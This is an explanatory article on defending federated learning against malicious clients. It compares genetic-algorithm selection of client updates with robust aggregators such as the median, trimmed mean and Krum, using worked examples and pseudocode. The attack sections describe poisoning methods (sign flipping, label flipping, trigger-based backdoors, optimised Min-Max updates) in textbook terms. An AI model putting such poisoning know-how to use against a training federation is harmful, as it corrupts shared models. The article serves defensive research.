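# Evolutionary selection of client updates as a defence in federated learning: robustness and cost

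## What is federated learning, and how can a malicious client harm it?

Federated learning is a way of training one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a central server, which merges the results into a new shared model. A client may be a phone, a hospital or a bank. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) at Google named the method and proposed it for phones in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, since phone owners have good reason not to upload everything they type and photograph. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google later used it in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in iOS 13, and distinguishes two settings. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or sensors,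 possibly billions of them, and each will probably take part only once. In cross-silo learning, the clients are organisations, typically between 2 and 100, and most of them take part every time.

The server has no access to the training data or the training process. It receives only a long list of numbers from each client, and whoever controls a malicious client can put anything in that list. One response is an evolutionary defence, which uses a genetic algorithm to decide which clients' results to keep, how heavily to weight them, or which formula should combine them. A genetic algorithm is a search that keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves it by selection, crossover and mutation.

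### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, which Avent and colleagues break into five steps. The server picks some clients that are free to take part, such as phones that are idle, charging and on wi-fi. Those clients download the current model. Each trains it on its own data, adjusting the parameters after every small batch of examples to reduce the error. The clients then send back their updates (either the new parameters or the change in them, which carry the same information), and the server combines them. The server applies the combined update to the shared model and starts the next round. When the clients are phones, a round typically involves 50 to 5,000 of them, and a model needs between 500 and 10,000 rounds.

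The standard rule for combining updates is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced. Suppose all $K$ clients take part in round $t$, and client $k$ returns the parameters $w_{t+1}^k$ after training on $n_k$ examples. The new shared model is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

where $n$ is the total number of examples across the clients. A hospital with 600 of the 1,000 patient records in a federation gets a weight of 0.6, and one with 100 records gets 0.1.

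In FedAvg, every client starts the round from the same model, and the averaging relies on this. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit-recognition networks produced a bad network when they had started from different random parameters. But if both started from the same parameters and then trained on different data, the average had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either parent.

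### Why one client is enough

A single client can move an average by any amount. Suppose ten clients carry equal weight and, for some parameter, the nine honest ones each send a change of +1. The attacker can make the average −5 by sending −59, which brings the sum to −50.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved the general version. Let the server compute any fixed weighted sum of the updates, $F = \sum_i \lambda_i V_i$, with no weight equal to zero, and let $U$ be whatever result the attacker would like. An attacker who controls client $n$ only has to send

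$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\, U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n}\, V_i$$

Substituting this into the sum cancels the honest terms and leaves $F = U$. Neither weighting clients by dataset size nor weighting them equally prevents this.

Such a client is Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a participant that may send anything, through fault or malice. The proof assumes the attacker can see every honest update, which a real attacker often can't. Without that knowledge, the attacker can't produce $U$ exactly, but can still wreck the model by sending an enormous vector. The server could prevent this by setting $\lambda_n$ to zero, but it would first have to know which client is Byzantine. Client selection tries to solve that problem, by evolutionary search or other methods.

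### The attacks

An attacker can corrupt either a client's training data or the update it sends. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the data and lets the client train and report as normal. In update poisoning, which most papers call model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly. Data poisoning is a special case of update poisoning, because training on corrupt data produces an update that the attacker could have written directly. Avent and colleagues conjecture that update poisoning is strictly stronger, though they knew of no formal proof. They also think that far more clients may be vulnerable to data poisoning, so it could still be the bigger worry on phones.

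Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack makes the model perform worse overall. A targeted attack changes the model's behaviour on a few chosen inputs and leaves the rest unchanged to avoid detection.

Five attacks turn up again and again in tests of defences:

- Label flipping is data poisoning, and can be targeted or untargeted. A client relabels its pictures of the digit 7 as 1s, then trains exactly as instructed.
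- Sign flipping is untargeted update poisoning. A client trains honestly and then reverses its update, so that a change of +0.2 becomes −0.2 and the model moves away from what the client learned.
- Gaussian noise is cruder still. The client ignores its data and sends random numbers from a bell curve.
- A backdoor is targeted. A client teaches the model to read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign carries a particular sticker, which is the trigger. Without the sticker the model reads signs correctly.
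- Some attackers optimise their updates to look normal. If honest clients send values between 0.8 and 1.2 for some parameter, and low values hurt the model, the attacker sends 0.8. Attacks of this family have names such as Min-Max, Min-Sum and Fang.

In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The crude attacks were surprisingly effective. Averaged over all the defences, sign flipping cut accuracy on MNIST from 95.1% to 57.9%, and Gaussian noise cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.2% to 50.3%.

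Even so, crude attacks are not a good test. The averages include defences with little protection against large outliers, and Zhang and colleagues say that statistical rules such as Krum and the median can deal with sign flipping and noise effectively. Optimised attacks are the main concern for a rule that already removes outliers. In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025), the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging, had a test error on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) of 0.21 with no attack and 0.47 under an optimised attack.

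Backdoors are hard to notice because they barely affect overall accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues tested BadNets, a simple backdoor attack, accuracy on MNIST averaged 94.2%, less than a percentage point below the figure with no attack. But the model gave the attacker's chosen answer on 73.3% of the images that carried the trigger.

### What a threat model has to specify

A claim that a defence works means little without a threat model, which describes the attackers the defence is meant to stop. The threat model has to cover at least the share of malicious clients, what they know, whether they collude, and whether the server holds any clean data.

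Most defences assume an honest majority, but the damage can still vary a lot with the size of the malicious minority. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of malicious clients on MNIST from 5 to 24 out of 50, accuracy fell by 15% under Gaussian noise and by 35% under sign flipping. The effect of a given share also depends on the setting. One compromised hospital out of ten is 10% of the federation and takes part in every round, while one compromised phone among millions may be selected once or never. If anyone can register new clients freely, an attacker can also increase its share by creating fake ones, which is called a Sybil attack.

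*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) classifies attackers as having no, partial or full knowledge. Attackers with no knowledge are rare in federated learning, because the server sends the current model to every participating client. The remaining questions are whether the attacker can see the honest updates and whether the attacker knows the defence. An attack designed around the defence in use is called an adaptive attack. A defence that has faced only off-the-shelf attacks has not been rigorously tested.

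Two colluding clients can defeat a rule that stops any lone attacker. In an example from Blanchard and colleagues, the server picks the one update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One Byzantine client sends a vector so remote that it pulls the mean of all the updates away from the honest ones. The other sends that mean, and the server picks it.

Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, are unusually explicit about most of this. They assume that at most half of the clients are malicious. Malicious clients may collude and may know the task and the training procedure, but honest clients can't see one another's updates. The server may also be dishonest, a possibility that most work on robust aggregation leaves out. They also state that the server receives every update in the clear. A server that picks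 among individual updates normally needs this access, but secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, removes it.

### Honest clients that look like attackers

All of this would be easier if honest clients sent similar updates. They roughly do when each client's data is a random sample from one common pool, in which case the data is called independent and identically distributed (IID). Real clients' data is rarely IID. A phone, for example, holds one person's messages, in that person's language and about that person's life. McMahan and colleagues treated non-IID data as a defining property of the federated setting from the start.

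Researchers usually simulate non-IID data by dealing out a standard dataset unevenly, and a Dirichlet distribution sets how unevenly. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, draw a vector $q$ of class proportions for each client:

$$q \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha p)$$

Here $p$ contains the intended overall class proportions, and $\alpha > 0$ is the concentration parameter. Each client's mix of classes approaches $p$ as $\alpha$ grows, and narrows to a single class as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

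The meaning of $\alpha$ depends on the formula, so the value alone is hard to interpret. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) uses $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}_K)$, with a vector of $K$ ones in place of proportions that sum to one. With ten equally common classes, $\alpha = 0.5$ in this notation gives the same distribution as $\alpha = 5$ in the notation with proportions. The value 0.5 is a popular choice (Zhang and colleagues use it too), and researchers who use it often describe it as severe.

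Skewed data can lower accuracy even without an attacker. Hsu and colleagues gave 100 clients 500 CIFAR-10 images each and trained with FedAvg. With five clients per round and one local pass over the data, accuracy fell to around 35% as the clients' data grew more different. It stayed above 75% when the server carried momentum over from earlier rounds, so much of the loss came from how the server applied the updates.

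Malicious updates are hard to filter out when honest clients have different data. If one hospital in a federation treats children and all the others treat adults, the children's hospital will send an honest update that points away from the rest. From the numbers alone, the server can't easily tell this update from one sent by a client with flipped labels. A rule that discards outliers will discard it, and the model will lose its only source of information about children. A looser rule lets attackers in. The Min-Max attack, for instance, keeps its update no further from the honest updates than they are from each other, so the attacker can move its update further when the honest updates differ more.

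An attack can do much more damage when the data isn't IID. On MNIST, with one local training step per round, Zhang and colleagues measured an average accuracy under the Min-Max attack of 87.2% with IID data and 27.6% with non-IID data. With no attack, the same change in the data lowered accuracy by about three points. On CIFAR-10 the drop under attack was smaller, from 67.1% to 49.9%, and a good part of it also occurred without an attacker.

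### The trusted validation set

If the server can't tell unusual updates from malicious ones by comparing them with one another, it can use a trusted validation set, which is labelled data that it holds and assumes to be clean. The server can build a model from some of the updates and test whether its accuracy on this data goes up or down. An unusual but honest update, such as one from a children's hospital, may then be kept, provided the validation set includes data from children.

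A little clean data can also serve as a reference. In *FLTrust* (2020), the server collects a small clean "root dataset", trains its own update on it, and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction. *FLTrust* reports that, even under adaptive attacks by a large fraction of the clients, this method produced models as good as FedAvg produces with no attack. In an independent test of 17 defences by Zhang and colleagues, it averaged about 80% accuracy against update poisoning on non-IID data, while the runners-up averaged about 66%.

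Clean data may be hard to get, though, because people use federated learning when they can't put the data in one place. Avent and colleagues warn that the server may have no holdout set that resembles the clients' data. Clean data can also miss backdoors, since testing a model on stop signs without stickers doesn't show how it classifies stop signs with them. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, data-poisoning attacks, most of them backdoors, succeeded 18.8% of the time against FLTrust on MNIST, the lowest rate for any defence they tested. On CIFAR-10 they succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 57.9% for plain averaging. Krum, which uses no trusted data, held them to 9.0% on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy was also lower, at 61.8% against 71.3% for FLTrust.

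## How does evolutionary search choose among client updates?

In principle, a server with a trusted validation set could average the updates in every possible subset of clients and keep the model with the lowest loss, a numerical measure of error. *FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as ideal but impractical, because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of clients.

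With $N$ clients, a server has $2^N - 1$ ways to keep at least one update. Ten hospitals give 1,023 combinations, and a server can often try them all. Fifty phones give about $10^{15}$. Fixing the number of clients to keep doesn't help much. *GA Approach to Optimize Training Client Set in Federated Learning* (Kang and Ahn, 2023) counts nearly $3 \times 10^{25}$ ways to choose 30 clients from 100. A genetic algorithm tries a tiny sample of these combinations in batches, using the scores from each batch to choose the next.

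### The steps of the search

The search needs an encoding, a way of writing down each candidate so that a program can cut it up and recombine it. The simplest is a mask with one bit per client, where 1 keeps the client's update and 0 drops it. Many papers borrow terms from biology and call the mask a chromosome and each bit a gene. *A Comparative Study of Common Nature-Inspired Algorithms for Continuous Function Optimization*, which credits the genetic algorithm to Holland, notes that the encoding depends on the problem and the operators depend on the encoding.

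The initial population usually consists of random masks, which rarely exclude every attacker when there are many. If each bit is a fair coin toss, a mask excludes all $m$ attackers with probability $2^{-m}$, which is one half for a single attacker and about one in a million for 20. So it makes sense to add a few masks by hand, such as the mask of all ones, which is plain averaging, or the masks that keep a single client. *EvoCSFL* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts from groups of clients that scored well in earlier rounds.

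The server then gives each mask a fitness score. It averages the updates the mask keeps, loads the result into the model and measures the model's loss or accuracy on the validation set. This step takes the most computation, because every new mask requires another pass over the validation data. Some methods therefore use a surrogate model, which predicts the score with less computation.

Selection determines which masks become parents. In tournament selection, the server draws two masks at random and the fitter one becomes a parent. In roulette-wheel selection, the chance of drawing a mask is proportional to its fitness. Both methods favour good masks but sometimes choose weaker ones, which keeps the population varied. In a tournament, the server can compare the two masks' losses directly. Roulette-wheel selection needs positive fitness values where higher is better, so its behaviour depends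 on how the designer converts losses into fitness.

Crossover combines two parents. In one-point crossover, the server picks a random position and joins the bits before it from one parent to the bits after it from the other. The leftover pieces make a second child. Crossover works well if each parent has a different part of the mask right. The one-point version tends to keep neighbouring bits together, which serves no purpose when the order of the clients is arbitrary. Uniform crossover avoids this by taking each bit from either parent at random.

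Mutation flips a few bits at random. Kang and Ahn flip each bit with probability $1/N$, so one bit per child changes on average. Without mutation, once every mask in the population drops a client, no later mask could include it.

Elitism copies the best mask into the next generation unchanged. Kang and Ahn's algorithm instead replaces the whole population, so it can lose a good combination it has already found.

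The search stops after a set number of generations, or earlier if a candidate scores well enough. *FedGP* (Pacioni, Fernández De Vega and Calvaresi) uses ten generations.

In the pseudocode below, a server searches over updates it has already received. The search uses Kang and Ahn's tournament selection, one-point crossover and bit-flip mutation, with a validation loss as the fitness and elitism added.

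```
Input:   models u[1..N] received this round, validation set V,
         population size P, number of generations G
Output:  a mask showing which models to average

fitness(mask):
    if mask keeps no client: return minus infinity
    candidate = average of u[i] over every i with mask[i] = 1
    return minus the loss of candidate on V

population = P - 1 random masks, plus the mask 11...1
best = fittest mask in population

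repeat G times:
    next = [best]                                  (elitism)
    while next has fewer than P masks:
        a = fitter of two random masks from population
        b = fitter of two random masks from population
        cut = random whole number from 1 to N - 1
        child1 = first cut bits of a + remaining bits of b
        child2 = first cut bits of b + remaining bits of a
        flip each bit of child1 and child2 with probability 1/N
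        add child1 and child2 to next
    population = next
    best = fittest mask in population

return best
```

The initial population includes the mask of all ones, which selects every client update, and the search always keeps the best mask found so far. The final mask therefore can't do worse than plain averaging on the validation set, although it can on other data.

### An example with five clients

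Suppose the model has a single parameter $w$, and five clients propose the values 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0 and −4.0. The validation loss is $(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at $w=1$. Averaging all five values gives 0, with a loss of 1. Crossing two parents, 11101 and 10110, after the second bit produces 11110 and 10101.

| Mask | Values kept | Average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11101 (parent) | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, −4.0 | −0.25 | 1.5625 |
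| 10110 (parent) | 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.933 | about 0.004 |
| 11110 (child) | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 10101 (child) | 1.0, 0.8, −4.0 | −0.733 | about 3.0 |

The first parent is worse than plain averaging, because it keeps the attacker and drops an honest client. But it also keeps client 2, which the other parent lacks. The child 11110 combines the good parts of both parents and drops only the attacker. Its sibling gets the bad parts and has the highest loss of the four, so it will probably lose its tournaments. Elitism then protects 11110 from mutation, since flipping its last bit would bring the attacker back and raise the loss to 1.

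The example also shows a weakness: the fitness function does not favour keeping four honest clients over keeping one. Seven of the 31 possible masks have a loss of exactly 0, and one of them, 10000, discards four of the five clients. This matters in a real federation because the discarded clients may hold data that the validation set barely covers. A designer who wants to keep as many honest clients as possible has to include that goal in the fitness function, for example by adding a small bonus for each client kept.

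### Other encodings

A mask is one of several encodings that researchers use. Each of the following tells the server to average the first four clients in the example:

| Encoding | Candidate | Choices available with $N$ clients |
|---|---|---|
| One bit per client | 11110 | $2^N - 1$ |
| List of client IDs | 1, 2, 3, 4 | every group of the list's length |
| Vector of weights | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | infinitely many |
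| Acceptance threshold | accept if loss is below 1 | at most $N$ |
| Formula tree | mean(C1, C2, C3, C4) | every formula within the size limit |

A mask can represent any subset of clients but not partial trust in a client, because the clients it keeps all count equally or in proportion to their data. It also doesn't fix the number of clients. Kang and Ahn wanted 30 per round, so they gave the lowest possible fitness to any mask that selected more than 30.

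Lin and colleagues represent a selection as a list of client IDs, which fixes the number of clients directly but makes crossover harder. Cutting the lists 3, 7, 1, 9 and 7, 2, 3, 5 in the middle and swapping halves gives one child 3, 7, 3, 5, which contains client 3 twice. Lin and colleagues instead use ordered crossover, which keeps a segment of one parent, say 7, 1, and fills the other places from the second parent in order, skipping repeats. This gives 2, 7, 1, 3. The list also records an order that has no meaning, so the same four clients can be listed in 24 ways. Lin and colleagues have to shuffle the lists they train their surrogate on so that it learns to ignore the order. The more frequent of their two mutations swaps two clients within a list, which leaves the selection unchanged.

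A vector of weights can express partial trust. *Federated Learning with Hypergradient-based Online Update of Aggregation Weights* (2026) describes the general form, in which the server gives client $k$ a weight $\theta_k \ge 0$ and the weights sum to 1. FedAvg is the special case where the weights follow dataset size, and a mask is the case where all the nonzero weights are equal. *Federated Learning With Dataset Splitting and Weighted Mean Using Particle Swarm Optimization* (Agarwal, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2024) searches for the weights with a particle swarm, a method related to the genetic algorithm. Candidates move through the space of possible weights, each drawn towards the best points found so far.

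Such an average always lies within the range of values the clients propose, so if every client proposes 0.8, no choice of weights will produce 1.0. *Revisiting Weighted Aggregation in Federated Learning with Neural Networks* (2023) removes this limit by multiplying the average by a positive factor $\gamma$, and fits $\gamma$ and the weights together on data held by the server. On CIFAR-10 with 50 clients and non-IID data, this raised accuracy from 66.9% under FedAvg to 75.6%. It needed no evolutionary search, because the loss changes smoothly with the weights and gradient descent can find good ones. The case for a genetic algorithm is stronger when the search is over bits, which can't change smoothly.

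Weights also make it easier for an attacker to stay in the average. In the five-client example, no mask that includes the attacker has a loss below 1. But if client 2 has a weight of 25/26 and the attacker 1/26, the average is exactly 1.0 and the loss is 0. The attacker's value happens to correct client 2's overshoot on the validation data, so removing the attacker would not improve the fitness.

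An acceptance threshold reduces the search to one number. The server scores each client separately and accepts every client whose score passes the threshold, so it can't keep one client and drop another that scores better. A genetic algorithm is unnecessary here, because $N$ clients have at most $N$ different scores and the server can try every cut-off.

Some methods rely on clients to apply the threshold themselves. In *A Federated Learning Framework against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2023), participants train only on data whose accuracy exceeds a set threshold. *A Comprehensive Survey On Client Selections in Federated Learning* (Gouissem, Chkirbene and Hamila, 2023) describes a scheme in which each device measures its own contribution and decides whether to take part. Either method can help an honest client with bad data, but a malicious client can ignore the threshold.

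A formula tree is the most flexible of the five encodings. Searching over formulas is called genetic programming, and FedGP applies it to aggregation. The leaves are the clients' models, and the branches are functions that combine them: addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, mean, median, absolute value and square root, with safeguards against dividing by zero or taking the root of a negative number. Crossover swaps branches between two trees, and mutation replaces a branch with a new random one. FedGP limits trees to five levels so that they don't become too slow to evaluate.

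Pacioni, Muller and colleagues note in *FedGP Resilience* that a tree can select, reweight or discard clients as needed. It can also combine updates in ways that no mask or weight vector can. In the example, median(C1, C2, C3, C4, C5) gives 1.0 without dropping any client. In a model with millions of parameters, the median may come from a different client for each parameter, whereas a weight applies to a client's whole update.

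But FedGP's trees can't calculate the overall distance between two updates, which rules such as Krum rely on, because their functions work on one parameter at a time. The leaves also refer to clients by position, so a formula that drops client 5 is useless in the next round if client 5 is then a different phone. Finally, many possible trees make no sense as ways of merging models, and the search has to use evaluations to rule them out. For instance, multiplying one network's parameters by another's almost always produces a useless network.

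### Choosing clients before training, or updates after it

The server can run an evolutionary search before training to decide which clients to invite, or after the updates arrive to decide which updates to use. Kang and Ahn search before training, as do Lin and colleagues. FedGP and the pseudocode above search after the updates arrive.

Choosing clients before they train saves work, since only the chosen ones have to train and send updates. It can also leave the server with more honest updates. *Shielding Federated Learning* (2022) gives a toy example with 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, and ten places per round. A random choice fills about three of the ten places with attackers. Even when the server discarded every malicious update, training was slower and the final accuracy about 5% lower than when honest clients filled all ten places. In both cases the server could identify exactly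 which clients were malicious, so the comparison measures only the effect of the wasted places.

A real server has to use a client's past behaviour to guess what update it will send. Lin and colleagues distinguish history-based methods, which use a client's record, from probe-based methods, which ask clients for a short preliminary training run. Neither gives the server the update the client is about to send, so a client can behave well for 50 rounds, or during the probe, and then attack. In cross-device learning, most phones have no record because they take part only once.

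Only a search that runs after the updates arrive can inspect the update the server is about to use, so it doesn't matter whether the client has a good record or none. However, every invited client has to train and upload an update, even if the server then discards it. The server must also be able to test the updates separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

Kang and Ahn's method shows how badly a choice based on past updates could go under attack. Their server holds no data, so it can't measure accuracy, and their fitness rewards clients that change the model a lot at low cost:

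$$\text{fitness}(c_1, \dots, c_N) = \frac{1}{\max_i \Delta\theta_i} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\Delta\theta_i \, c_i}{g(i)}$$

Here $c_i$ is client $i$'s bit, $g(i)$ is the cost of communicating with that client, and $\Delta\theta_i$ is the difference between the last model the client sent and the current shared model. This difference is out of date for clients that haven't taken part recently. Kang and Ahn therefore fill 27 of the 30 places from the best mask and choose the other three clients at random, which refreshes some of the outdated differences.

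For the five clients, with the shared model at 0 and equal costs of 1, the formula gives the attacker a contribution of 1.0 to the fitness, as much as the four honest clients combined. The algorithm also reserves a place in the next round for the client with the largest recorded change. Kang and Ahn designed the method to make training more efficient, and preferring large changes is reasonable for that purpose, but as a defence it would favour selecting the attacker again.

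### Why search over combinations?

Scoring clients one at a time is much simpler than searching over subsets, but the main argument for the search is that an update's value can depend on which others the server keeps. In the five-client example, adding client 2 (1.2) to client 1 (1.0) raises the loss from 0 to 0.01. Adding it to clients 1 and 3 (1.0 and 0.8) lowers the loss from 0.01 to 0, because it balances client 3. Something similar could happen with non-IID data, where two hospitals with opposite mixes of patients may each pull the model off course alone but correct each other when the server keeps both.

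A method that ranks clients by their individual scores can miss such combinations. FedGreed sorts the clients by validation loss, starts with the best one, and adds the others in order until one fails to lower the loss of the average. Suppose three clients propose 1.3, 1.4 and 0.5, and the ideal is again 1. FedGreed starts with 1.3, which has a loss of 0.09, and stops there because adding 1.4 raises the loss to about 0.12. A search over subsets can find the best subset, 1.4 and 0.5, which has a loss of 0.0025 even though it leaves out the client with the best individual score.

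Only experiments can show how often this happens with real networks, and the example may overstate the gain. Averaging all three clients' updates gives a loss of 0.0044, nearly as low as the best subset's. To show that the search itself helps, an experiment has to compare it with a simple ranking that uses the same validation data.

The search also can't find interactions between clients that the fitness doesn't measure. Kang and Ahn's fitness is a sum with one term per client, and no term depends on the other clients. The best group of 30 is therefore the 30 clients with the highest $\Delta\theta_i / g(i)$, which sorting all 100 clients by that ratio would find exactly. Lin and colleagues argue that existing methods overlook the collective characteristics of a group. Their score treats a group as only as fast as its slowest member, but its model-performance term averages scores calculated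 separately for each client, so it can't detect whether two updates balance each other.

### What the search can't guarantee

A genetic algorithm may not find the best subset. Rudolph, in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms*, proved that the canonical version, which selects parents in proportion to fitness and has no elitism (always keeping the best solution found so far), never converges to the best solution, because mutation can always break up a good population. Versions with elitism do converge.

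This is a good reason to use elitism, but it's a weak guarantee. It applies only as the number of generations grows without limit, so it doesn't show how good the result will be after ten. Trying every subset in turn would also find the best one eventually. The proof also assumes that the problem doesn't change during the search. That's true within a single round, when the server has all the updates and a fixed validation set, but not for Kang and Ahn's method, which produces one generation per training round while the clients' records keep changing.

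A search can also get stuck when masks with very different numbers of attackers get about the same score. Suppose that 20 of 50 clients are malicious, and that any one of them can wreck the model. A mask with 12 attackers and a mask with one attacker will then both produce a model that guesses at random. If the fitness is accuracy, their scores will be about the same, so selection can't favour the mask that is nearly clean. Almost every random mask will include at least one attacker. Using loss as the fitness may help, since it can still differ between two useless models. Including masks that keep a single client may also help, because 30 of the 50 are clean. Weaker attacks can be easier to search against, because removing each attacker improves the score a little.

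Even a perfect search only finds the subset of updates with the best measured fitness, and that measurement has some error. If a server tests models on 100 images, a model whose true accuracy is 90% will score between 87% and 93% only about two thirds of the time. Pacioni, Muller and colleagues use a population of 50 over ten generations, which produces up to about 500 candidates, and the winner's score will be partly due to luck. The effect of luck is smaller than it would be for 500 unrelated models, because the candidates share many of the same updates and are tested on the same images. But the effect grows with a longer search, and halving the measurement error takes four times as many validation images.

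## How do statistical robust aggregators work, and what do they guarantee?

A statistical robust aggregator replaces FedAvg's average with a fixed formula that limits the influence of outlying updates. The result depends only on how the updates compare with one another, so the server needs no validation data or search. This makes these rules the natural baseline for an evolutionary defence, which must protect the model better than they do to justify its overhead.

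Below, the server receives $n$ updates $w_1, \dots, w_n$, and $b$ is the largest number of Byzantine clients it has to tolerate.

### The rules

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. For parameter $j$, the server takes the middle of the $n$ values:

$$\mathrm{Median}(w_1,\dots,w_n)[j] = \mathrm{median}(w_1[j],\dots,w_n[j])$$

If most clients are honest, the attackers can't push this value outside the range of the honest ones.

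The trimmed mean also works one parameter at a time. The server sorts the values, drops the $b$ largest and the $b$ smallest, and averages the rest. With $w_{(i)}[j]$ for the $i$-th smallest value,

$$\mathrm{TrimmedMean}(w_1,\dots,w_n)[j] = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{i=b+1}^{n-b} w_{(i)}[j]$$

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates. Each update gets a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $n-b-2$ closest neighbours:

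$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2$$

Here $N_i$ is the set of those neighbours. The server uses the single update with the lowest score and discards the others. It breaks ties in favour of the client with the lowest number. Counting only the closest neighbours defeats the two colluding clients described earlier, because a distant vector no longer affects the scores of the honest updates.

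Multi-Krum calculates the same scores but averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. The name isn't used consistently. In *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, Yang and Imam (2025) take the update Krum selects and average the $n-b$ updates closest to it, which can differ from the set with the lowest scores.

Bulyan combines both approaches. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the server first uses Krum scores to select a set $M$ of updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the $\beta$ values in $M$ that lie closest to their median:

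$$\mathrm{Bulyan}(w_1,\dots,w_n)[j] = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i \in M_j} w_i[j]$$

where $M_j$ contains the $\beta$ members of $M$ that are closest for parameter $j$. The second step deals with an update that is close to the others overall but has a few extreme parameters. Bulyan needs many more honest clients than the other rules do.

| Rule | Condition | Most attackers among 5 clients | Among 10 | Among 50 |
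|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $b < n/2$ | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| Trimmed mean | $b < n/2$ | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| Krum, Multi-Krum | $2b + 2 < n$ | 1 | 3 | 23 |
| Bulyan | $4b + 3 \le n$ | 0 | 1 | 11 |

*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) adds one more neighbour to each of Krum's scores, which raises Krum's limit to $b < n/2$, the same as the median's.

### The five clients again

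In order, the five values from the earlier example are −4.0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, so their median is 1.0. If the server assumes one attacker, the trimmed mean always drops one value from each end, so it removes the honest value 1.2 along with −4.0. The other three values average about 0.93.

For Krum, $n-b-2 = 2$, so each score adds up two squared distances.

| Client | Value | Two smallest squared distances | Score |
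|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0, 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0, 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 5 | −4.0 | 23.04, 25 | 48.04 |

Clients 1 and 4 tie, and the tie goes to client 1, so Krum returns 1.0. Multi-Krum with $m=4$ averages the four honest values and also returns 1.0. Bulyan can't be used here because it needs at least seven clients to tolerate one attacker.

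Whatever the fifth client sends, the median stays at 1.0 and the trimmed mean stays between 0.93 and 1.07. But the example favours these rules, because the honest clients send similar values and two of them send the same one.

### What a guarantee promises

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed the definition of robustness that much of the later theory uses. An aggregation rule $A$ is $(n, b, \kappa)$-robust if, for any $n$ updates and every subset $S$ of $n-b$ of them,

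$$\left\lVert A(w_1,\dots,w_n) - \bar{w}_S \right\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert w_i - \bar{w}_S \rVert^2$$

where $\bar{w}_S$ is the average of the updates in $S$. The left side is the squared error of the result, if $S$ is the honest group. The right side is $\kappa$ times the variance within that group. So the less the honest clients disagree, the closer the result has to be to their average, and a smaller $\kappa$ is a stronger guarantee.

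In the example, the four honest values have a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.02. The trimmed mean has a squared error of about 0.0044, or 0.22 times the variance. Plain averaging returns 0, so its squared error is 50 times the variance. The attacker can make that ratio arbitrarily large, so no finite $\kappa$ works for plain averaging.

The bound has to hold for every subset because the server doesn't know who is honest. Client 5 might be the children's hospital and client 1 the attacker. The honest mean would then be −0.25, which is 1.25 away from the median of 1.0. This error is within the guarantee because its square is only a third of the honest group's variance, which is now 4.7. A robust rule can therefore ignore the children's hospital in every round without violating its guarantee.

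No rule can make $\kappa$ arbitrarily small. Suppose four clients send 1 and the fifth sends 0. If the fifth is the attacker, the honest clients have zero variance, so the rule must return exactly 1. If the fifth is honest and one of the others is the attacker, the inputs are the same, so the rule still returns 1. But the honest mean is now 3/4 and the variance is 3/16. The squared error is 1/16, a third of the variance, so $\kappa$ must be at least 1/3. In general, $\kappa$ must be at least $b/(n-2b)$.

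Ignoring numerical constants, Allouah and colleagues calculated how close the common rules come to this limit:

| Rule | $\kappa$, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Best possible | $\frac{b}{n-2b}$ |
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{b}{n-2b}\left(1+\frac{b}{n-2b}\right)$ |
| Krum | $1+\frac{b}{n-2b}$ |
| Median | $\left(1+\frac{b}{n-2b}\right)^2$ |

When attackers are rare, $\kappa$ approaches zero for the trimmed mean but not for Krum or the median. The trimmed mean still averages nearly all the honest updates, while Krum keeps one client's update and the median keeps one or two values per parameter.

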